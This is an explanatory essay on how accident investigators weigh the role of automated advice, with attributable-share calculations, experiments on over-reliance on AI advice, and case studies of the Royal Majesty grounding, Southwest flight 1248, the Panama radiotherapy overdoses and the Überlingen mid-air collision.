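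Records of what other people did in earlier cases are useful because nobody involved knew how the later case would end, but these records are often incomplete. After the crash, Air France searched its recorded flight data and found six more airspeed incidents that crews had not reported as such. Investigators can also run simulator trials with the advice removed. But pilots in a simulator expect something to go wrong, and the BEA noted that familiar training exercises do not reproduce the startle that this crew experienced.

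### The share of decisions attributable to advice

If investigators can estimate how often people make a given wrong decision with and without the advice, they can calculate how many of those decisions the advice accounts for. Let p1 be the rate of the wrong decision among people who receive the advice, and p0 the rate among similar people who do not. The share attributable to the advice is:

(p1 − p0) / p1

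Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how much of the disease among smokers is due to smoking. As an invented example, suppose a dosing program wrongly recommends a tenfold dose. Of 100 doctors who see the recommendation, 40 prescribe that dose. Of 100 similar doctors who work without the program, 10 make the same mistake. Then:

(0.40 − 0.10) / 0.40 = 0.75

About 10 of the 40 doctors would have made the mistake anyway, and the other 30 made it because of the advice. If investigators know only that a particular doctor saw the recommendation and prescribed the tenfold dose, there is a 75 per cent chance that the doctor would not have done so without it. If 30 of the unaided doctors had made the mistake, the chance would be 25 per cent.

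The civil courts' standard of proof, the balance of probabilities, requires a share above 50 per cent. Under the formula, the share is that high only when the advice more than doubles the rate of the wrong decision. For the share to pass the Australian bureau's 66 per cent, the advice has to nearly triple that rate.

Investigators must make several assumptions to apply the result of a group comparison to one case. The two groups must differ only in whether they received the advice, which is easiest to ensure by assigning people at random. If only hospitals with overworked staff bought the dosing program, for example, some of the extra mistakes would be due to overwork. The groups' task, training and time pressure must also resemble those of the real case.

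The formula also assumes that the wrong advice never prevents the mistake. If it sometimes does, the formula gives only a minimum for the share of mistakes due to the advice. Some doctors might find a tenfold dose so odd that they look it up, and avoid a mistake they would have made alone. Suppose this happens to 5 of the 10 doctors who would have made the mistake unaided. Then only 5 of the 40 mistakes would have happened anyway, and the advice accounts for the other 35, or 88 per cent.

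Both rates must also count the same mistake. A doctor who would have prescribed half the correct dose without the program would also have been wrong, but would not have caused an overdose.

Finally, the formula applies only if the investigators know nothing else about the decider that would change the estimate. If a nurse remembers the doctor naming the tenfold dose before opening the program, the average for 100 doctors no longer applies. The formula is most useful when there is little evidence about the individual, and it covers only the link from advice to decision.

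### Experiments with wrong advice

Researchers can measure both rates by deliberately giving some people wrong advice. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people recruited online. Participants answered six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that the AI model almost always got wrong, then randomly assigned participants to answer with or without its advice.

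When no money was at stake, people without the advice got 27.5 per cent of the answers right, and people with it got 9.2 per cent. In the first experiment, the advice also reduced the share of questions people left unanswered from 36 to 6 per cent. In the one experiment that measured confidence, it raised the average rating from 30 to 76 out of 100 when no money was at stake. When each right answer earned ten cents and each wrong one cost ten cents, people with access to the AI answered more accurately, but they still did worse than people without it.

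The last of the five experiments is the closest to a cockpit display, because the advice appeared without anyone asking for it. With no money at stake, people without advice got 27 per cent of the questions right, left 35 per cent unanswered and got 38 per cent wrong. People with advice got 7 per cent right, left 1 per cent unanswered and got 92 per cent wrong. The attributable share is (0.92 − 0.38) / 0.92, or about 59 per cent. That meets the balance of probabilities standard but not the Australian threshold, even though the advice had a large effect. The share would be higher for the particular wrong answer that the AI gave, since people working alone also make other mistakes.

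These results also suggest that without the advice, a person might have waited or asked a colleague instead of making a decision. Investigators would miss this possibility if they compared only the wrong choice with the right one.

The percentages do not apply directly to hospitals or cockpits. Film trivia is a narrow test, the sums of money were tiny, and Marcoccia and colleagues did not test whether people react the same way to an AI that is usually right. Expertise does not seem to remove the effect entirely. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites research from 2020 in which dermatologists became less accurate when an AI showed them a wrong answer.

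Averages can hide the harm from wrong advice. *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes*, a newsletter article by Illingworth (2026), describes an experiment in which researchers at Stanford University and the UK AI Security Institute had 416 people check an AI's output for errors, bias and unsafe actions. People working alone judged 62.5 per cent of cases correctly, and those with one of two AI assistants scored 61.7 or 64.5 per cent, so the assistants appeared to have almost no effect. But where the AI was wrong, people caught only 20.6 per cent of errors with an assistant, compared with 36.7 per cent without one. Gains in the other cases cancelled out this loss.

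People with an AI assistant missed 79.4 per cent of the errors and people without one missed 63.3 per cent, so the advice accounts for only about 20 per cent of the misses among people who had it. On these figures, a person who missed an error with the assistant would probably have missed it without one. An investigator might still blame the advice for a particular miss after reading that AI help nearly halved people's ability to catch mistakes.

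### When the decider already agreed with the advice

In most laboratory studies, researchers ask participants for an answer before showing them the advice, so they can see what each person would have done without it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI when they should, and 20 of them used this method.

von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, set out what the two steps can reveal. If a person's first answer was right, the advice was wrong and the person switched to it, that is over-reliance. If the person kept the right answer, that is correct self-reliance. When the first answer was wrong and the advice right, switching is correct reliance on the AI, and refusing to switch is a mistaken reliance on oneself. All four outcomes require the first answer and the advice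 to differ. If they were the same, the final answer would match both, and nobody could tell whether the person relied on the advice or simply stuck to an existing view.

Counting how often people's decisions match the advice overstates its influence. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering quiz questions with AI help, found that only 7.7 per cent of final answers matched neither of the AI answers they were offered. But people working alone got just over a third of the questions right, so in some of the matching cases they must have known the answer already.

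Accident investigators seldom have a record of what a person thought before seeing the automated advice. They may find one in a radiologist's draft, saved before the software marked the image, or in a remark on a cockpit recording. Even then, advice from earlier cases may have shaped the person's initial judgment. In an experiment by von Felten and colleagues, 46 people diagnosed imaginary patients before and after seeing an AI's opinion, and repeated use could influence the diagnoses they made before any advice appeared. Similarly, a doctor who has used a dosing program for years may have picked up its errors, so that a dose estimated from memory partly reflects the program's earlier advice.

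Agreement can also change what a person does next. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Ozdaglar, 2026) models a worker who combines a personal judgement with an AI's recommendation when both rest partly on the same evidence. A worker who does not notice the overlap counts that evidence twice, so a more capable AI can make the worker less accurate. *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (Zewe, 2026), MIT's account of this research, gives the example of a radiologist who treats the AI's agreement as confirmation of a wrong diagnosis.

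In an invented example, a doctor who thinks a fracture is as likely as not sees a faint line on an X-ray, which raises the odds of a fracture to 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. A program then reports a fracture, which it does four times as often when there is one as when there isn't. If the program used independent evidence, its report raises the odds to 16 to 1, or 94 per cent. If it was only reacting to the same faint line, the chance is still 80 per cent.

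People sometimes give an AI too little weight. Ozdaglar applied the model to ChatBench, a dataset of people answering questions with the help of AI models. The help raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, but people gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. In the model, some distrust can be useful because it offsets the double counting.

To find out whether double counting mattered, investigators can examine other decisions besides the one the advice addressed. Suppose the doctor orders a second scan whenever they put the chance of a fracture below 90 per cent. Without the program, the doctor would diagnose a fracture and order the scan. After counting the faint line twice, the doctor makes the same diagnosis but skips the scan. An investigator who looked only at the diagnosis would conclude that the program had no effect.

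## When people followed wrong output

When wrong output leads to an accident, investigators usually ask whether the person who acted on it could have discovered the error. The accident looks like the user's failure if the person had the means to catch the error, but if nothing on the screen showed it, investigators look at the designer's role. They faced this question after a cruise ship ran aground in 1995, after a cancer hospital in Panama gave patients radiation overdoses in 2000 and 2001, and after an airliner overran a snowy runway in 2005.

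### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston around noon on 9 June 1995. At 10.25 the next evening, with 1,509 people on board, it ran onto a shoal about 10 nautical miles east of Nantucket Island. Its officers thought it was 17 miles away, in the shipping lane to Boston. No one was injured, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. According to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the trouble began about 52 minutes into the voyage, when the antenna cable of the ship's GPS receiver came apart at a connection.

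Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to dead reckoning. It started from the last known position and calculated each new one from the ship's compass heading and speed, without allowing for wind or current. An east-north-east wind pushed the ship west-south-west. The ship drifted 17 miles in about 33 hours, an average of only half a knot.

The ship's autopilot used the position from the receiver to steer, which is automatic control. But the officers also plotted the displayed coordinates on a chart every hour and concluded that the ship was on course. Used this way, the position was advice, and the officers could have questioned it each time they plotted it.

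The receiver signalled the change with a series of chirps lasting one second, and from then on its small screen showed "SOL" and "DR", which meant that the position no longer came from satellites. The officers knew what the letters meant, but all testified that they had not seen them before the grounding. The crew noticed the letters immediately afterwards. The receiver could also have set off a separate, more noticeable alarm, but nobody had connected one.

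The autopilot had its own loud alarm for unreliable position data. It made its own dead-reckoning estimate and sounded the alarm if this differed from the receiver's position by more than 200 metres. That works while the receiver has satellites, because the two positions then come from different sources. Once the receiver was also using dead reckoning, both positions depended on the same compass and speed readings. If drift had carried the ship a distance *d* off course, both were wrong by *d*, and the difference between them was:

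*d* − *d* = 0

The alarm would therefore have stayed silent however far the ship drifted.

Different assumptions by two manufacturers were part of the problem. Raytheon's receiver marked its dead-reckoning positions as invalid but still labelled them as GPS data. The autopilot, made by STN Atlas, did not check for the invalid mark. STN Atlas had expected a GPS receiver without satellites to send blank fields or stop sending positions, and it said nobody had told it that this receiver would switch to dead reckoning.

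### What the ship's officers could have checked

The officers had several ways to find the error. The ship carried Loran-C, a navigation system that uses radio stations on land, and at the time of the grounding it showed the correct position. The second officer, who was on watch, regarded it as a backup in case the GPS failed and did not compare their positions. The chief officer, who had the watch before him, testified that he had compared them at 5 and 6 p.m. and found the two positions about a mile apart. If the drift was steady, they should have been about 14 miles apart by then. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two systems.

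The ship also had a shallow-water alarm, but it was still set to zero, which the crew used in harbour to stop it sounding continuously. At the usual setting of 3 metres, it might have alerted the second officer as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

The crew could also have compared the GPS position with what they saw outside. Early that evening, the chief officer tried to do this with the buoy he expected to pass at the entrance to the shipping lanes. An object appeared on the radar at the expected time, bearing and distance. The glare of the setting sun hid it from view, and he assumed it was the buoy. It was probably a different buoy, marking a wreck well to the west, which by coincidence seemed to confirm the GPS position.

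The second officer had more evidence that something was wrong. Lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights, and finally blue and white water dead ahead, but he took no action. He never saw the next buoy in the lane, but he told the master (the ship's captain) that he had when asked. He later explained that the GPS showed the ship on track and that perhaps the radar had not picked up the buoy. The master also checked the chart and a map on the radar screen, but both relied on the same GPS data. Seeing the buoy would have been an independent check on the ship's position, but the second officer's answer was based on the GPS too.

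### Why the NTSB named overreliance

The NTSB's statement of probable cause begins with the officers' overreliance on the automated features of the bridge. The board believed they had come to depend on the autopilot's alarm instead of monitoring the instruments. When GPS reception had been poor before, the radar map had jumped and the alarm had usually sounded, so a steady map and a silent alarm seemed to mean the position was good. The board accepted that the officers probably did not know about the alarm's limitation, but still considered it inappropriate to rely on the alarm alone.

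Investigators need a standard for how much reliance is appropriate before they can call it excessive. The board took its standard from long-established watchkeeping practice, under which officers approaching land identify the buoys they pass. It found that the grounding would not have happened if the chief officer and the second officer had followed this practice. This but-for finding is strong because the evidence was available and would have contradicted the GPS.

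In its probable cause, the board cited the officers' reliance on automation, the cruise line's failure to train them adequately, deficiencies in the design of the bridge system and in the procedures for using it, and the second officer's failure to act on signs that the ship was off course. It listed weak international standards for training and equipment as contributing factors. The second officer had learned the system in three weeks on board, without a classroom course or examination, and no international rule required more. STN Atlas had warned in its manual that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a system that worked faultlessly.

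*Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II*, in the trade magazine Professional Mariner, complained that the NTSB had concentrated on automation "to the virtual exclusion of basics". This seems unfair, since the probable cause includes the second officer's failure to respond to what the lookouts saw, which is a matter of basic seamanship.

Ladkin, Sanders and Stuphorn (2003) applied Why-Because Analysis, the method that had exposed the gap in the DC-10 finding, to the NTSB's report. They identified two factors that the probable cause did not name, the wrong setting of the depth alarm and the incomplete standard for passing data between the ship's instruments. The NTSB's general reference to design deficiencies could cover the data standard, but it did not explain how the invalid positions had got through. Because the crew was responsible for the depth alarm and the industry for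 the data standard, adding both factors would have made the statement more complete without clearly shifting the emphasis towards either group.

### Southwest Airlines flight 1248

On 8 December 2005 a Southwest Airlines Boeing 737 landed in snow at Chicago Midway airport and ran off the end of the runway. It broke through the airport fence and hit a car on a public road, killing a six-year-old boy. The NTSB's *Runway Overrun and Collision, Southwest Airlines Flight 1248* (2007) examines a laptop program the pilots had used to decide whether they could stop in time.

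Southwest's pilots entered the wind, the aircraft's weight and the braking conditions, and the program calculated a stopping margin, the length of runway that would be left ahead of the aircraft when it stopped. The airline allowed them to land with any positive margin. That evening, air traffic control passed on reports that braking was good or fair on the first half of the runway and poor on the second. The program could not accept a mixed report, so the first officer tried "fair" and "poor" separately and got margins of 560 feet and 40 feet.

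The 40-foot margin was for the wrong wind. The pilots had entered a wind that gave an 8-knot tailwind, but Southwest did not allow landings with more than 5 knots of tailwind when braking was poor. When the tailwind was above the limit, the program calculated the margin as if the tailwind were exactly at the limit. The screen showed the 8-knot tailwind in white on red and gave the wind limits at the bottom, but it did not indicate that the margin was for 5 knots. With the actual tailwind, the program would have shown a margin of minus 260 feet, meaning that the aircraft would stop 260 feet beyond the end of the runway.

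The pilots were also wrong about whether the margins included the effect of reverse thrust, which slows an aircraft after landing by directing air from the engines forwards. The program included it for this model of 737, but not for the two other models that Southwest's pilots flew. The crew believed the program never included it, so they expected reverse thrust to give them several hundred feet more than the screen showed. Until a week before the accident, the airline's operations manual had been wrong about this in two of the three places that mentioned it.

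Southwest had also programmed the computer with less cautious performance data than Boeing recommended for slippery runways. The table gives the margins in feet.

| Braking condition | Shown to the pilots | Southwest's data with the actual tailwind | Boeing's data with the actual tailwind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 560 | 560 | −260 |
| Poor | 40 | −260 | −2,070 |

For poor braking, using the wrong wind overstated the margin by 300 feet. The choice of data made a difference of another 1,810 feet. The pilots could not have seen that on the screen, and Southwest had no procedure for checking the program's figures against another source.

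### Whether better information would have changed the decision to land

The pilots could have avoided the landing without finding any of these errors. Under Southwest's manual, they had to use the worse term when a braking report was mixed. That meant treating braking on the whole runway as poor, which limited the tailwind to 5 knots. The tailwind was 8 knots, so they would have had to divert. They knew about the limit but not the rule for mixed reports, which the airline did not routinely cover in training. Three Southwest crews had landed shortly before them after similar reports, so by the logic of the substitution test, the decision to land was ordinary for that airline on that night.

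The NTSB found that the pilots "may have elected to divert" if they had seen margins for the actual wind or known that the figures already included reverse thrust. The cautious wording seems right, because the pilots had already decided to divert if braking was poor along the whole runway, so the misleading 40-foot margin applied to a landing they did not intend to make. They seem to have treated the mixed reports as closer to fair, for which the screen showed a margin of 560 feet. A negative margin for poor braking would still have been a warning, since braking was poor on half the runway and the cockpit recording showed that the small margin worried them. But it would not have contradicted the 560-foot figure, which best matched their view of the runway.

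Knowing about the reverse thrust might have mattered more, because it affected both figures. The pilots would have realised that the 560 feet had no hidden reserve.

The board was firmer about Boeing's data, which would have produced a negative margin even for fair braking and so "required" the pilots to divert. Strictly, that finding is about the airline's rules, and the crew had already broken one without knowing it. But the pilots were calculating and discussing margins, so they would probably have diverted if the margin had been negative. Among the contributing factors, the board mentioned that the program did not show its assumptions and that the airline added no safety margin, but it did not specifically mention the decision to use less cautious data than Boeing's.

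### Why late reverse thrust became the probable cause

Southwest's pilots were supposed to select reverse thrust as soon as possible after landing. The captain said he tried and could not move the levers, and that the automatic brakes then distracted him from trying again. Neither pilot had landed with automatic brakes before. They thought the airline's new policy on using them was already in force, but it was due to start four days later. About 15 seconds after touchdown, the first officer noticed that the levers had not moved and selected reverse thrust. It took full effect about three seconds later.

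The NTSB calculated that the aircraft would have stopped on the runway if the pilots had used maximum reverse thrust promptly and kept it on. Four other Southwest 737s of the same model had stopped there in the previous 21 minutes, all using reverse thrust early in the landing. The board named the late use of reverse thrust as the probable cause and attributed it to the pilots' unfamiliarity with the automatic brakes. The contributing factors it listed were the program's design, the failure to divert, the airline's guidance and training, its introduction of the brakes without a practice period, and the lack of a safety margin.

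One advantage of this choice is that the finding about reverse thrust rests on calculations about the aircraft, while the finding about the program depends on what the two pilots would have decided. However, the decision to land passes the but-for test even more easily, because the aircraft could not have run off the runway at Midway if the pilots had diverted to another airport. The evidence for causation alone therefore does not explain why one of the pilots' failures is the probable cause and the other a contributing factor.

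The board members disagreed on this point. AviationPros' *Pilot Faulted in Air Crash* (2007) reports that at the meeting Steven Chealander, a retired airline pilot, argued that the decision to land should be more than a contributing factor. "The decision to land is what allowed these events to occur," he said. Another member, Kitty Higgins, thought the crew had been conscientious but had lacked current information about the landing conditions. All five members signed the final report, which kept the decision to land as a contributing factor.

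Chealander's version would have linked the probable cause more closely to the computer, because the program's output influenced the decision to land. But it would also have made the pilots' judgement more prominent, and someone reading only that sentence might have blamed them more. Even with the board's wording, the AviationPros headline names only the pilot. The Air Line Pilots Association objected that blame should not focus only on the pilot.

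The ranking also obscures a connection between the late reverse thrust and the program. The pilots thought reverse thrust would give them extra room, but the program had already counted it in the displayed margin. By the time the first officer selected reverse thrust, they had used up distance that the margin depended on.

After the accident, Southwest changed the program to show how much reverse thrust it assumed and to use the actual tailwind. If the tailwind is over the limit, the program now gives no margin. The airline also added a 15 per cent safety margin to its landing calculations. The NTSB asked the Federal Aviation Administration to require airlines' cockpit computers to display critical assumptions automatically. It pointed out that the paper charts these computers replaced had included them in their notes.

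### The Panama radiotherapy overexposures

The Instituto Oncológico Nacional, a cancer hospital in Panama, used a computer program to work out how long to expose each patient to a radiation beam. Staff placed metal blocks in the beam to shield healthy tissue. The hospital's physicists traced each block's outline on a tablet to enter it into the program, which accepted up to four blocks for each beam. When a doctor wanted to use five, the physicists at first left the smallest one out of the calculation, which made the dose a few per cent too low. In August 2000 they began to enter several blocks as if they were one.

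The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sent a team of experts at the government's request. The IAEA's *Investigation of an Accidental Exposure of Radiotherapy Patients in Panama* (2001) sets out the steps that led to the wrong result:

1. The physicist traced the inner edges of all the blocks in one loop.
2. The physicist then traced their outer edges in a second loop, going in the same direction.
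3. The physicist entered, once for all the blocks, the share of radiation that passes through them, which was 5 per cent.

The program accepted this shape and drew the blocks in the correct positions, but it miscalculated how much radiation would reach the tumour. To find the treatment time, it divided the prescribed dose by the dose rate at the tumour:

treatment time = prescribed dose / dose rate

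In the IAEA's test at a depth of 10 centimetres, the calculated dose was about half what it should have been. Halving the calculated dose rate doubles the treatment time, so a patient treated for that long would get about twice the prescribed dose.

Patients received an overdose if the physicist traced the second loop in the same direction as the first. For some patients, the physicist traced it in the opposite direction, and the treatment time was essentially correct. The manual stated that it made no difference whether an outline ran clockwise or anticlockwise, which may have been true of a single outline but was not true of two loops. The IAEA team produced the same error with just one small block in a corner of the beam, so the number of blocks was not the problem.

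### What happened to the patients

The hospital found that it had used the wrong treatment times for 28 patients between August 2000 and March 2001. Eight of them had died by the time the IAEA team visited in May 2001. The team judged radiation to be the probable cause of at least five of these deaths, attributed one to cancer, and did not have enough information about the other two. Most of the 20 survivors had bowel injuries, and the team expected about three quarters of them to develop serious complications, some of which could be fatal.

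All 28 patients had received too much radiation, but the team did not attribute every symptom to the overdose. Radiotherapy at the prescribed dose can also injure healthy tissue, and a few patients had only the effects doctors would expect from that dose. Others had pain or disorders unrelated to radiation. The hospital's error could therefore have caused a patient's overdose without causing everything the patient later suffered.

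### Why nobody at the hospital found the error

Nothing on the program's screen warned the physicists, but they could have discovered the error by calculating a treatment time by hand or measuring the dose in a tank of water. They might also have noticed that the times were unusually long. When the IAEA team checked ten other patients with similar cancers, most had times of 0.5 to 0.8 minutes per beam. One of the overexposed patients had times of about 1.4 minutes for two beams and 1.7 minutes for the other two.

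At the hospital, one physicist copied the program's results into the patient's chart, and another checked and signed them. This could catch a copying mistake, but both assumed that the program had calculated the time correctly. In November 2000, doctors noticed that some patients had unusually prolonged diarrhoea and asked the physicists to review their treatment plans. The physicists found nothing wrong, because the charts matched the program's output. They did not identify the problem until March 2001.

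An outside audit in February 2001 also missed it. The auditors tested the program and found its doses accurate to within about 2 per cent, but nobody had told them about the new way of entering blocks, and the hospital had no written procedure describing it.

### How the IAEA divided its findings

The IAEA team called the attempt to get around the four-block limit the initiating event. The physicists had not tested the new method or asked the manufacturer about it. The team also found that the software made the error easier because it accepted several ways of entering blocks, gave no warning, and produced a normal-looking diagram. The team questioned whether the instructions were clear enough. Its other main finding was that the hospital had quality checks for the radiation machine but none for the planning program. It thought that a heavy workload and having staff split between two sites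 may have made people less alert to unusual treatments.

All three main elements pass the but-for test. The overdoses would not have happened if the physicists had kept to the old method, if the program had rejected the new method or calculated the treatment times correctly with it, or if somebody had checked those times before the first patient's treatment. The team did not rank the three elements, and it expressly left the question of responsibility to others.

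Even so, its wording sometimes puts more weight on the human factors. An IAEA notice to governments said that the cause "lay with the entering of data" into the planning system, while the full report attributes the accident to a combination of human and technical factors. The report's summary says the physicists' method differed from the one in the manual. But the team's technical section says that the manual did not explain how to trace the outlines, and that users had to infer from separate passages that each block needed its own entry.

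The manual did contain a disclaimer that users should verify results independently. This supports holding the hospital responsible for the missing check, especially since the calculation could easily be done by hand. It is a weaker defence of the software, because a general instruction to check everything does not identify the dangerous entries. The team recommended that manufacturers make such software as foolproof as possible and put specific warnings in the manual and on the screen.

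### Prosecution in Panama and action in the United States

The criminal case in Panama concentrated on the people who had used the program. In 2004 a court convicted two of the hospital's physicists over the patients' deaths and sentenced them to prison. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration acted against the manufacturer, Multidata Systems International. In 2003 the company agreed to a court order that restricted its business until it complied with federal quality rules for medical devices.

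The criminal court had to decide whether individuals were guilty, while the American order concerned the company's compliance with manufacturing rules. Neither proceeding required a finding on how much the software contributed to the deaths, so the outcomes do not divide fault between the physicists and the company. The physicists faced heavier personal consequences, but that does not show that they contributed more to the overdoses.

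### Do checkable errors fall on the user?

The three investigations suggest a possible pattern in which investigators hold users responsible for errors they could have checked, and designers partly responsible for hidden assumptions. The Royal Majesty seems to fit the first half, because the officers had Loran-C, buoys and a depth alarm, and the NTSB listed their overreliance first in its finding. Flight 1248 seems to fit the second half, because the pilots could not see the program's assumptions and investigators listed its design as a contributing factor.

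But the two NTSB findings do not fit the pattern. The error on the ship was much easier to discover than the assumptions in the cockpit program, yet the board included deficient design in the probable cause of the grounding and listed it only as a contributing factor at Midway. The difference may have more to do with whether the crew had another chance to prevent the accident after acting on the wrong output. The pilots at Midway could still have prevented theirs by using reverse thrust promptly. The ship's officers had no such separate task, because avoiding the shoal depended on discovering that the position was wrong.

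Another reason Flight 1248 is an awkward example of a hidden error is that the crew could check the decision to land, even though the program did not show how it had calculated the margin. The program showed in red that the tailwind was over the limit for poor braking, and under the airline's rule for mixed braking reports, that was enough to rule out the landing.

The Panama case fits both halves of the pattern. The screen did not show the miscalculation, but a calculation by hand would have revealed it. The same is true of many formula errors, such as the one in the risk model that JPMorgan used in 2012. The IAEA made findings against both the users and the software without saying which mattered more. A jury might have assigned each a percentage of the fault, as one did after the 1995 air crash near Cali, Colombia, but the IAEA's task did not require that.

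Whether an error was checkable also explains little, because people can find almost any error with enough time and another source of information. It may matter more whether checking was somebody's job. The ship's master had ordered his officers to report if they failed to see a buoy, and the NTSB criticised the second officer for not doing so. Southwest had not asked its pilots to verify the program's figures, and the NTSB criticised the airline over them. In Panama, the hospital required a second person to check the copying but not the calculation, and the IAEA treated the missing check as a weakness in the hospital's quality system. This explanation fits the three cases better than whether the error was checkable, but three cases, two from the same agency, are too few to establish a rule.

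A check also has to be independent of the output it tests. Suppose that each of two checks misses one error in ten. Together they will miss only one in a hundred if they fail independently, but they may still miss one in ten if they rely on the same faulty information. The ship's alarm compared two positions calculated from the same readings, and the second physicist in Panama compared a chart with the output a colleague had copied it from. An investigator who counts such checks as chances to find the error will overestimate how easily the people involved could have found it.

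## When people did not follow correct advice

Rejecting a correct warning seems to be the clearest example of a human cause. The machine detected the danger in time, and following its advice would have prevented the harm, so the rejection passes the but-for test. The advice cannot have misled the person, and investigators do not have to work out what the person would have done without it, which was the hardest question about Air France 447.

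This reasoning identifies the rejection as a cause but does not explain why it happened. In 2002 an airline crew over southern Germany descended when a cockpit system commanded a climb. In 2013 a doctor and a pharmacist in San Francisco dismissed warnings about a 39-fold overdose. Nobody disputed that these people had rejected correct advice, but the official and published accounts attribute much of what happened to other factors.

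### How TCAS works

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) exchanges radio signals with the transponders of nearby aircraft and calculates how soon each one will be at its closest. Above 20,000 feet, it gives a traffic advisory when about 48 seconds remain, and the crew should then look for the other aircraft but not manoeuvre. At about 35 seconds, it issues a resolution advisory, a spoken and displayed command to climb or descend. According to *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's account of the German accident, the designers assumed that a pilot would reach a climb or descent rate of 1,500 feet per minute within five seconds, without asking air traffic control first.

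When both aircraft carry TCAS, their computers coordinate so that one crew receives a command to climb and the other a command to descend. Doing the opposite of a TCAS command is unusually dangerous because the pilot then moves the same way as the other aircraft, whereas ignoring most warnings only leaves the original hazard in place.

### The last 50 seconds over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were approaching each other at right angles near Überlingen, both at 36,000 feet. They collided, and all 71 people on board the two aircraft died. The German accident investigation agency, the BFU, reconstructed the events from flight recorders, radar and radio recordings. Its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) describes a single controller in Zurich who was working at two screens and trying to arrange the landing of a third aircraft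 while the telephone lines were down. The controller noticed the conflict 43 seconds before the collision.

| Seconds before the collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Traffic advisory | Traffic advisory |
| 43 | The controller tells the crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet | |
| 38 | The instructor in command orders a descent | |
| 36 | TCAS commands a climb, but the crew starts down | TCAS commands a descent, and the captain follows it |
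| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction, and the crew acknowledges it | |
| 22 | | TCAS commands a faster descent |
| About 20 | The controller reports traffic to the right, but the Boeing is to the left | |
| 13 | | The crew reports a "TCAS descent", which the controller does not hear |
| 8 | TCAS commands a faster climb, but the crew keeps descending | |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

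The instructor had therefore chosen to descend two seconds before TCAS commanded the climb. A copilot sitting behind, who had no duties on that flight, pointed out that TCAS was commanding a climb. The instructor replied that the controller was guiding them down. The copilot mentioned the command again when TCAS strengthened it, but nobody reconsidered the decision.

The BFU assumed that the crew would have obeyed TCAS if the controller had not already told them to descend. If the controller had given that instruction a minute earlier, the aircraft would have stayed safely apart and TCAS would not have issued any commands. If the controller had not noticed the conflict, the crew would probably have followed TCAS and climbed, and the aircraft would have missed each other.

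Under the but-for test, the Boeing crew's decision to obey TCAS was also a cause, because if the Boeing had stayed at 36,000 feet, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. The investigators nevertheless found that the Boeing's crew had reacted correctly. The Australian bureau's definition would not count the crew's decision as a contributing factor either, because it requires a factor to have increased risk, and following a TCAS command normally reduces risk.

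### Immediate and systemic causes

The BFU listed two immediate causes. Air traffic control did not notice in time that the aircraft were getting too close, and told the Tupolev to descend when it could no longer ensure the required separation. The Tupolev's crew followed that instruction and kept descending after TCAS advised them to climb.

It also listed three systemic causes. First, TCAS was not properly integrated into the aviation system, and the rules and instructions for it were incomplete and partly contradictory. Second, managers at the Swiss air traffic control company had not made sure that controllers staffed every open workstation throughout the night. Third, the managers had for years tolerated one controller working alone in quiet periods while the other rested.

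The sentence about the crew mentions the controller's instruction before the TCAS command, so readers learn that the pilots had received two contradictory orders. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reported both orders but described the crew as having ignored the command to climb. The headline of Swissinfo's *Crash report blames controller and Russian pilots* presented a no-blame investigation as blaming individuals, though the article also named the air traffic control company. Legal fault was a matter for the courts, and a Swiss court later convicted four of the company's employees.

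The agency wanted to fix some problems that were not on its list of causes. Johnson's *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report* (2004), written for the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol, compared each recommendation with the causes. Two recommendations, on planning maintenance work and on backup telephones, did not correspond to any listed cause. Maintenance work on the Zurich systems that night had removed a visual alert that would have warned the controller about two and a half minutes before the collision. Johnson thought the investigators had paid too little attention to how the company should have assessed the risks of that work beforehand.

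### Whether TCAS or the controller had priority

Pilots must normally follow controllers' instructions. The designers of TCAS intended its commands to override those instructions, since it issues a command only when normal separation has failed. But the documents available to pilots in 2002 did not make this clear.

ICAO's operating procedures described TCAS as an aid to pilots and left them "full authority" to choose how to resolve a conflict. The rule that pilots must avoid manoeuvring against a TCAS command was in a different ICAO document, an annex that mainly dealt with technical specifications. The manufacturer's guide called the system "a backup" to air traffic control. The BFU thought pilots could take this to mean that the controller's instructions took priority.

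The Tupolev's manual described following the controller's instructions as the most important way to avoid a collision, and TCAS as an additional instrument, but it also prohibited manoeuvres opposite to a TCAS command. The crew therefore broke an explicit rule, though the manual's guidance was conflicting. The FAA goes further, describing both crews as following the procedures their airlines had trained them to use. That is too generous to the Tupolev's crew, given the prohibition.

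Their training had not prepared them to choose between TCAS and the controller. They had studied TCAS in a classroom but had not practised with it in a simulator. The Boeing's crew had trained in a simulator, but not with a TCAS command that contradicted the controller.

The investigators gave possible reasons for the instructor's decision: strong confidence in air traffic control, doubt that TCAS justified disobeying a controller, or ignorance that the other aircraft would probably receive the opposite command. They could not tell which applied, or whether several did. They also noted that the instructor had made the decision in an authoritarian way, which may have discouraged others from speaking up.

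The controller's mistaken report of traffic to the right may have encouraged the crew to keep descending. *Tu154M and B757, midair collision, near Überlingen, Lake Constance, Germany, July 2002*, a page by the German research group RVS, suggests that the crew thought a third aircraft was nearby but missing from their display. If so, descending away from it could have seemed sensible even while TCAS was commanding a climb. But the report came about 16 seconds after the first command, so it can't explain why the crew began to descend.

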